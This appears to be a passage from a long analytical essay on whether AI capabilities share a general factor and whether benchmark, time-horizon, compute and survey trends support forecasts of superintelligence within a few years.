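Later studies have mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one across ten widely used benchmarks and concluded that many of them measure the same thing. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, found one large factor and a second of borderline significance. Models that scored high on the second factor were good at agentic tasks and poor at vision and advanced maths, which a colleague of Burnham's recognised as the profile of Anthropic's Claude models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, found that the dominant factor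 explained a larger share of the variation in scores than the other studies did.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | HELM, a collection of tests | Largest of three factors: 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Burnham | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
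| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% without the time trend |

In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, so the general factor, which Spearman proposed for people, looks stronger in machines.

Part of Krakauer's 90% arises because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Spelling, running and arithmetic scores would similarly correlate among children aged five to fifteen, because older children are better at all three. To adjust for this, Krakauer fitted a trend to each benchmark by release date and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, so a model that does better than expected for its release date on one benchmark tends to do so on the others.

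Other things besides release date can raise every score at once. Two models from the same month may differ greatly in size and cost, and Ilić and Gignac found that larger models score higher on the general factor, though with diminishing returns. A company with more money and computing power could do better on every test even if each skill needed separate work. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers know the popular benchmarks and optimise for them. Shalizi notes that human test scores correlate best when researchers leave out people with special training for one of the tests. Leading models are more like pupils coached for all the tests, which would also make their scores rise together.

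Coaching is also relevant to what the factor measures. Ilić and Gignac ask in their title whether they had found intelligence or achievement, and Krakauer reports that they concluded it was achievement. The models resembled someone who has learned a great deal, but they showed little sign of being able to reason through unfamiliar problems.

Krakauer argues that the general factor is now weakening. It explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released in the following six months. He thinks this happened because laboratories stopped using the same approach and began to specialise. That may be right, but the samples are tiny, and the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach full marks on the easier tests, their scores have less room to differ, and this alone can lower the correlations.

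He also subtracts the general factor and finds that the remaining correlations are mostly negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same figure. Once the first component is removed, a model that does better than expected on some of five equally weighted tests must do worse than expected on others, which pushes the average correlation to about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The correlations that stay positive are more informative. They link competition maths with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks.

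### Epoch's single scale

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a Capabilities Index that gives each model one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a percentage. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The group fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of about 83% and 93% on WinoGrande.

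A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on the same scale if other models connect their tests. The fit is good, with the single number accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. *Messier* (2026) fitted a similar formula to results on individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks, and its ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's.

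Ho and colleagues write that a single number "of course" cannot capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose one for simplicity. For example, they note that Claude models do better than the formula predicts at fixing software and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models do the reverse. The index also leaves out speed and price, and its benchmarks lean towards maths and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes a warning from Epoch that narrower models "may receive low ECI scores, despite being very capable within their domain". It also shows that the choice of index can affect a conclusion, since one of its findings held up on a rival scale based on users' preferences but not on another based on benchmarks.

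The numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every α. Scores of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 therefore don't mean that GPT-5 is 66% more capable. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. Epoch's index is a useful summary of which models do better on current benchmarks, but a straight line on its graph isn't evidence that an underlying ability is growing at a steady rate.

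### A strong factor and a jagged profile

Factor analysis compares models with one another, so it can miss tasks that all of them do badly. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 at maths, and 1, 2 and 3 at learning from experience. The correlation is perfect and one factor explains all the variation, yet the best model is still very poor at the second task. If all three scored zero on it, the scores would have no variance and the task would drop out of the analysis. Models can therefore show a strong general factor and still be jagged, meaning superhuman at some tasks and poor at others.

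In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose a definition that shows a system's profile of abilities. A system qualifies as AGI if it matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this standard into ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which puts g at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Each ability counts for 10% of an AGI score, and 100% means AGI. *AI Evaluation* (2014) had already noted that the theory's broad abilities roughly match the subfields of AI, but expressed doubt that researchers were ready to test for them.

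The score alone can mislead, because a system with full marks on nine abilities and none on the tenth gets 90%, as does a system with 90% on all ten. But the pass mark of 100% avoids the problem of arbitrary weights, because a system can reach it only by reaching adult level on every ability listed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the systems tested in 2025 failed because they had critical deficits, notably in storing long-term memories, despite being strong in areas that rely on knowledge. It also criticizes the definition for leaving unclear whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it.

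A harder problem is that the ten abilities come from psychologists' studies of how people differ, and machines' abilities may not divide up in the same way. A person who knows a great deal must be able to form new memories, for example, but a language model can acquire its knowledge in training and then store nothing that happens to it afterwards. The list also covers only digital abilities, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to do a physical task such as making a bed. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the list with a standard one of 16 broad human abilities, which includes smell, touch and bodily movement.

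Some gaps in AI systems' abilities have narrowed, but others remain. Abstract visual puzzles, which most adults find easy and the models of 2024 found very hard, no longer clearly separate the best systems from average people. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said in 2026 that models were strong at code and maths and that their reasoning was becoming more general, but that they still could not learn from experience (The Decoder). This limitation is close to the weakness that stood out in 2025.

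The question can also mean either whether a system's abilities are becoming more even or whether the system is getting closer to matching people at everything. Suppose a system goes from 120% of human performance at maths and 40% at driving to 400% and 90%. The gap between its best and worst abilities has grown, but it is much closer to matching people at both. Only the second change matters for the prospect of superintelligence, because a very uneven system can still beat people at everything. Evidence that models are specialising, such as Krakauer's, is therefore weak evidence against superintelligence.

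### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued in public about whether general intelligence exists, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun said on a podcast that the concept makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which he considers specialised, as he and Goldfeder's group also argue. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because people cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

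Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he held that brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines, the idealised computers that can run any program, and so could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game, science and the 747.

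LeCun and Hassabis were mostly talking about different things. LeCun was describing what people can do with the memory and speed they have, and Hassabis was describing what a system could learn without those limits. Both descriptions could be true of the same brain. Hassabis's standard is also incomplete, because an ordinary laptop is an approximate Turing machine too, and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. General intelligence in his sense depends on being able to find the right program by learning, which is much harder than being able to run any program. His point about the invention of chess is better evidence, because it concerns what people have actually learned to do outside the conditions in which they evolved.

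Despite the quarrel, the two men disagreed little about the AI systems of the time. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos a month later, both said in separate remarks that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis described current systems as "nowhere near" it.

### Realists and pluralists

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025), Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard argue that disputes like this one come from two conceptions of intelligence that researchers seldom state. Realists hold that intelligence is a single, universal capacity that science can discover and use to rank different systems. Pluralists hold that there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a particular body and environment, and that comparing them on one standard is impossible or meaningless. A desert ant finds its way home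 by keeping track of distances and directions, which works well in open desert but would fail in a forest. A realist would say that the ant and a human walker solve the same navigation problem by different means, while a pluralist would say that they have different problems, which only an outside observer would describe as the same.

When a larger model's benchmark scores in law, medicine and mathematics rise together, realists think a single capacity is growing, and they see g in people as a single capacity too. Pluralists think the model has absorbed enough patterns to do well on many tests designed by people, and they regard g as a convenient summary. When the model fails, realists look for a missing component that engineers can add, while pluralists take the failure as a sign that the machine works differently from a mind.

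Oldenburg and colleagues, for example, contrast a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers, which called GPT-4 an early and incomplete form of AGI, with a 2021 essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Mitchell warned against treating success at narrow tasks as a first step towards general intelligence. She borrowed a joke that this was like saying the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. Her essay appeared two years before GPT-4, but her objection also applies to GPT-4's scores.

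Few researchers fully accept either realism or pluralism. Ho and colleagues use the realist method of ranking models on one scale, but deny that one number describes them. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with strict pluralism. If every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

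### What could decide between them

Both camps can explain a stronger general factor in next year's benchmark scores, so finding one would not settle the matter. Burnham's version of the disagreement is easier to test. He contrasts a "deep" world with a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and all developers can do is raise that ability. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

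Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook programs built for particular language tasks, which is some evidence for the deep world. However, Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths, which slightly favours the contingent world. Burnham suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and checking whether it correlates with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they cannot tell which benchmarks would be unusual for the models.

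A controlled experiment would be more direct. A laboratory could take two copies of one model, train one further on mathematics, and use the same computing power to train the other on more of the general text it learned from before. It could then test both on law, map reading and negotiation. If the copy trained on mathematics did clearly better on all three, that would be good evidence of a deep ability, while a gain in mathematics alone would suggest separate abilities. Repeating the experiment with other skills would show how much each contributes to the rest. Training on AI research would give an estimate of c, the strength of transfer from that skill to others.

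Committed realists and pluralists could both keep their views after such a result. A realist could explain narrow gains by saying that this kind of model is a poor approximation of true intelligence, and a pluralist could explain widespread gains by saying that the tests all reward the same human habits. A forecaster could use the estimate of c without resolving that dispute.

Even a thoroughly contingent world would not rule out superintelligence. Burnham sees no limit in principle to how many skills developers could train into a model one by one, and he expects broad improvement to continue for as long as investment does. But generalisation would help little, and "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". Progress would be slowest on work for which training data is scarce or success is hard to check.

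## Do recent trends support a forecast of superintelligence within years?

Forecasts that put superintelligence a few years away mostly extend trends. The best known is the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which is driven by growth in computing power and in how efficiently engineers use it. None of these trends measures intelligence, so a forecaster also has to argue that their continuation would lead to a system far better than people in nearly every domain.

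### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon in hours of human work. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of a set of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, as fast as they can. The length of a task is the average time taken by those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. It measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and agents typically finish a task several times faster than a person would.

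GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon at 80% reliability was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

METR (2026) calculated in January that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate for models since 2023 as a faster 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. But the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. METR now warns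 that its standard suite gives unreliable results above 16 hours.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer. In the full title, METR also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The trend has held up fairly well under outside checks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

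Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For an AI, a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult than a two-minute one, but above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the early growth thus required little improvement in ability. This doesn't apply to the recent growth, because the leading models of 2025 were already well past 30 minutes and horizons kept doubling.

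### From eight hours to a working month

Suppose a model has a time horizon of eight hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 21 times as long, so a horizon that long is 4.4 doublings away. Reaching it would take 18 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 31 months if it doubles every seven, as METR originally estimated.

| From 8 hours to | Doublings | Months, doubling every 4 | Months, doubling every 7 |
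| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A working week (40 hours) | 2.3 | 9 | 16 |
| A working month (167 hours) | 4.4 | 18 | 31 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 8.0 | 32 | 56 |

An error in the starting point has a fairly small effect on the forecast. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR's figure, the model is 1.2 doublings further from the target, which adds about five months at the faster pace. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect the further the target is from the current horizon. For a target of one working year, it moves the date by two years.

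The calculation assumes a stable rate of growth, but so far the rate has changed. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. This faster growth supports forecasts of an earlier arrival, but it may not last. Companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If that spending explains the faster growth, the boost should fade once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget.

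The forecast also assumes that METR's tasks resemble real work. The tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can score them. METR compares an eight-hour task to a day's work by a new hire or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. However, it has found similar exponential growth in other domains, and if a lagging domain improves at the same rate, it will reach the same horizon later. A domain where horizons are 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at the faster pace.

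The step from long tasks to superintelligence is the weakest part of the argument. A model with a time horizon of one working month would have an even chance of completing a task that takes a competent person a month, provided a computer can score the work. Such a model would be worth a great deal of money, but it would still be far from greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains. The scale is also poorly suited to measuring abilities beyond human level, because a task that no person can complete has no human completion time. To get from long tasks to superintelligence, forecasters usually also assume that AI able to do a researcher's job will speed up the development of its successors.

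### Work that a computer cannot score

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and benchmarks are easiest to build for those same tasks. Benchmark results may therefore make AI systems look more capable than they are at other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested models on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 get a grade of "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish, which would make them much harder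 to extrapolate.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

The most useful figures come from inside OpenAI, which published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help:

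| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended heavily on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, treats these numbers as a refutation of the famous charts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates horizons at 80% reliability from Epoch's index and compares them with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the estimate is 26.7 hours, 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's real research work. Naam says the gap is growing.

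This is strong evidence that a benchmark horizon doesn't describe what AI can do in an office. It is weaker evidence against rapid progress, because OpenAI's table suggests that progress was rapid. Agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. In October, their success rate was 11 percentage points lower on tasks twice as long. If it fell by the same amount with the next doubling, agents would have completed about 24% of tasks of eight to 16 hours, roughly their March result for tasks of two to four hours. That would be two doublings in seven months, close to METR's pace.

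Both findings can be true, since agents may be getting much better at long tasks while still failing at a fair number of short ones. The tasks themselves may cause some of those failures. If people sometimes ask for something impossible, or leave out information the agent needs, no agent will reach 80% and the horizon at that level will look very short. The comparison between March and October also has a weakness, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents and may have learned which ones agents do well.

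OpenAI's own milestones should be read with the same care. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A system that finishes about a third of its day-long assignments unaided is useful, but the November figures do not support the reliability that "intern" suggests.

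### Chips, algorithms and data

Computing power is the easiest input to measure. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Ho and colleagues, whose capability index puts models on a single scale, estimated that better algorithms also cut the computing power needed to match a given result to about a sixth each year.

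The two gains multiply. Sixfold annual growth in both would give 36-fold growth overall, a doubling every 2.3 months. With 2.5-fold growth in chips, overall growth falls to 15-fold, a doubling every 3.1 months. A large slowdown in chips therefore causes a moderate slowdown overall, as long as algorithms keep improving at the same rate. The calculation is rough because chip sales are not the same as the computing power that goes into a model.

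In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published in December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders' estimates have typically been too high. If algorithms matter most, a chip shortage threatens the trend less than many people assume. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test their ideas, so a chip shortage could eventually slow algorithmic progress.

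Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its latest five-yearly assessment in November 2026. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel thinks that scaling, the use of ever more data and computing power, drove the main advances of the past five years. It thinks scaling is now reaching its limits because good data that models haven't been trained on is becoming scarce and the computing power behind the leading models is too expensive. The panel expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models, and letting models reason for longer.

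According to the headline on Constantin's article, scaling is "running out of road", which weakens any forecast that simply extends spending. But the panel expects progress to continue by other means, and if Kaplan is right, those means have already produced most of the progress. The disagreement with people who expect superintelligence soon is therefore smaller than it looks. However, a trend that depends on discoveries is harder to extrapolate, even when it has been steady, because a company can order chips two years in advance but can't order a discovery.

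Funding shortages and public opposition could also interrupt the growth in computing power. AI100's panel finds that AI "is not yet paying its way", and investors will not fund ever larger data centres indefinitely without a return. In the same month, US voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

### The autumn's proofs and Newport's missing inventions

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, rejects the extrapolation altogether. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), he writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that if it is, it is "many, many key technical innovations away". He argues that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. AI companies reply that their models will make the missing inventions themselves, which Newport calls a rhetorical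 crutch that futurists have relied on since the 1960s.

Within weeks of that essay, AI produced some of its most impressive results yet. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a committee of outside experts accepted it. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and that further proofs kept coming, some from Google.

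These results refute the idea that language models can only rearrange what people already know, but Newport did not claim that. Mathematics is the extreme case of work that a computer can check, since software can verify every step of a formal proof. Systems that learn by having their answers checked would be expected to succeed there, and their success is weak evidence that they can judge which research direction is worth a year's effort. The proofs therefore do not refute Newport's main claim, but they make it harder to defend, because a critic who says that key inventions are missing must now explain why whatever produced these proofs will not produce those inventions too.

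Newport's essay does not name the inventions, so we cannot check which have arrived. The ability to keep learning after training is an obvious candidate, because researchers have not solved it and people in most jobs depend on it. Another is good judgment without quick feedback. Newport is probably right that scaling alone would not supply either. But if algorithms account for most recent progress, the companies have been relying on new ideas as well as scaling for years, and the need for more is not evidence about how long the next ones will take.

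His demand for technical details is the stronger objection, since none of the trends above shows how a system that is excellent at checkable work would become excellent at everything else. He also complains that self-improvement is an old trope, but this is a weak objection because an idea from the 1960s can still be right.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast that draws on time horizons is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

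Much of the criticism concerns the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6, 3.24 and so on. This infinite series adds up to 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it started at eight minutes or eight hours. If each doubling takes 5% less time instead, it becomes infinite after 80 months. A few years of noisy measurements are hardly enough to distinguish 5% from 10%, so the forecast depends largely on a number the forecaster has to choose.

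An infinite horizon is conceivable. It would mean that longer tasks were no harder for the AI, much as someone who can reliably add two-digit numbers can add up a column of any length. There is also reason to expect some acceleration, since an agent that can notice and correct its own mistakes might handle a year's work almost as well as a month's. Acceleration makes little difference to short extrapolations. With it, going from a horizon of eight hours to one of a working month would take 15 months instead of 18.

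The forecasters accept much of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what time horizon an AI would need to automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the work of software engineers at the leading companies.

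Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029, before accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff.

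Their dates have moved both earlier and later. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding, the point at which a company would rather lay off its software engineers than give up AI for coding, was late 2029. In April he moved it to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He did so partly because of new data and partly because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which led him to cut the 80% horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

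The group revised its forecasts again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

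The revision rests heavily on one estimate. METR examined Anthropic from the inside and concluded that it was making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI, though METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate that moved the forecast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration compounds, which is a question about the returns to AI research and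 not about the trends themselves.

Company scientists have moved in the same direction. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis called AI systems "nowhere near" human-level intelligence, but by October he expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). In November Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg (2026) reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Both forecasts are for AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence. Using them to date superintelligence would require a further forecast of how long it takes to get there from AGI.

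### What researchers expect

Critics also claim that predictions of near-term superintelligence have little basis in scientific consensus. Surveys can test this, though none includes a question that exactly matches the claim.

The largest survey of AI researchers is by Katja Grace and colleagues, who in late 2023 questioned people with papers at leading AI conferences. Rost (2026) reports in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that, among 2,778 researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. The chance of reaching it by 2027 was put at 10%. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is more demanding than most definitions of AGI and not far short of superintelligence.

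The answer depends heavily on the wording of the question. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, the median was 2116 rather than 2047. The two answers should be close, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Rost notes that in earlier work by Grace's group the median also varied with the framing, from the mid-2050s to the late 2060s. These researchers clearly had no settled date in mind, and a median such as 2047 hides this by looking precise.

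About 15% of the people Grace and colleagues approached replied, and those with strong views may have been more willing to reply. Publishing papers on machine learning also does not make someone good at forecasting the field's progress.

In a survey for the 2025 panel on the future of AI research run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question was about a method and gave no date, so the result doesn't show that experts reject the whole prospect of AGI, though people often cite it as proof that they do. Someone who expects one new idea to lead to AGI in 2030 would have answered "unlikely", as would someone who thinks AGI will never arrive.

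AI100's assessment is much more recent, but it is the judgment of a 12-person panel, not a survey, and the panel warns that the assessment will be out of date by the time anyone reads it. The surveys are even more likely to be out of date. Grace and colleagues collected their answers when the best models could manage only minutes of software work, so we can't assume that the respondents would say the same after the autumn of 2026.

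The charge is therefore half right. These surveys show no consensus either way on whether superintelligence is a few years away, so a company leader who implies that researchers agree it is close is, according to these surveys, misrepresenting the field. But researchers who put a 10% chance on machines outdoing people at every task within about four years were not treating the idea as science fiction.

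### Who has been wrong

Optimists have been naming dates too early since Good, though the recent misses are smaller. Greenblatt had thought very fast progress might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. In tdo's forum thread, one reader pointed out that the superexponential curve from *AI 2027* required a four-hour horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2025, about ten times GPT-5's. Another noted that *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% on a well-known coding benchmark by the end of August, when the best score was 75%.

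Forecasts of slower progress have been no more accurate. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. The median forecast of the researchers Grace surveyed moved 13 years earlier between one survey and the next. In September 2026 Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argued in MIT Technology Review that the summer's mathematical breakthroughs were less novel than they appeared. They may have been right about those results, but their argument was a very poor guide to what happened that autumn.

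Optimists who published numbers were mostly right about the direction of progress and wrong about its speed. Progress fell short of the pace forecast in *AI 2027* by between a quarter and a third. Sceptics have more often avoided dates, so their record is harder to score. AI has sometimes done something soon after they said it could not, but figures from OpenAI and Epoch largely support their claim that success on benchmarks would not carry over to ordinary work.

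Given that record, it is reasonable to expect that within a year or two AI will take on checkable software tasks that would occupy a person for a week or more. Extrapolating to a date for superintelligence requires assuming that the trend will last several times as long and extend to work for which METR does not expect a clear trend any time soon. Forecasters who name 2027 or 2028 therefore rely more on the belief that AI will speed up its own improvement than on the measured trends.

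## Would AI that does AI research improve without limit?

Forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 or 2028 depend on recursive self-improvement. The full argument for an intelligence explosion has six premises.

1. AI will become able to do AI research as well as the people who now do it.
2. Companies will then be able to run far more AI researchers than they now employ human ones.
3. The extra research will improve AI faster than further improvements get harder to find.
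4. Nothing else the research needs, such as chips for experiments, data or time, will hold it back for long.
5. The improvement will continue until AI is far better than people at AI research.
6. Those gains will carry over to nearly every other domain.

All six are empirical, and if they are all true, superintelligence follows soon after AI takes over AI research. Good reasoned that a machine that surpasses people at everything would also surpass them at designing machines. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show that each new machine would bring as large an improvement as the last, or bring it as quickly.

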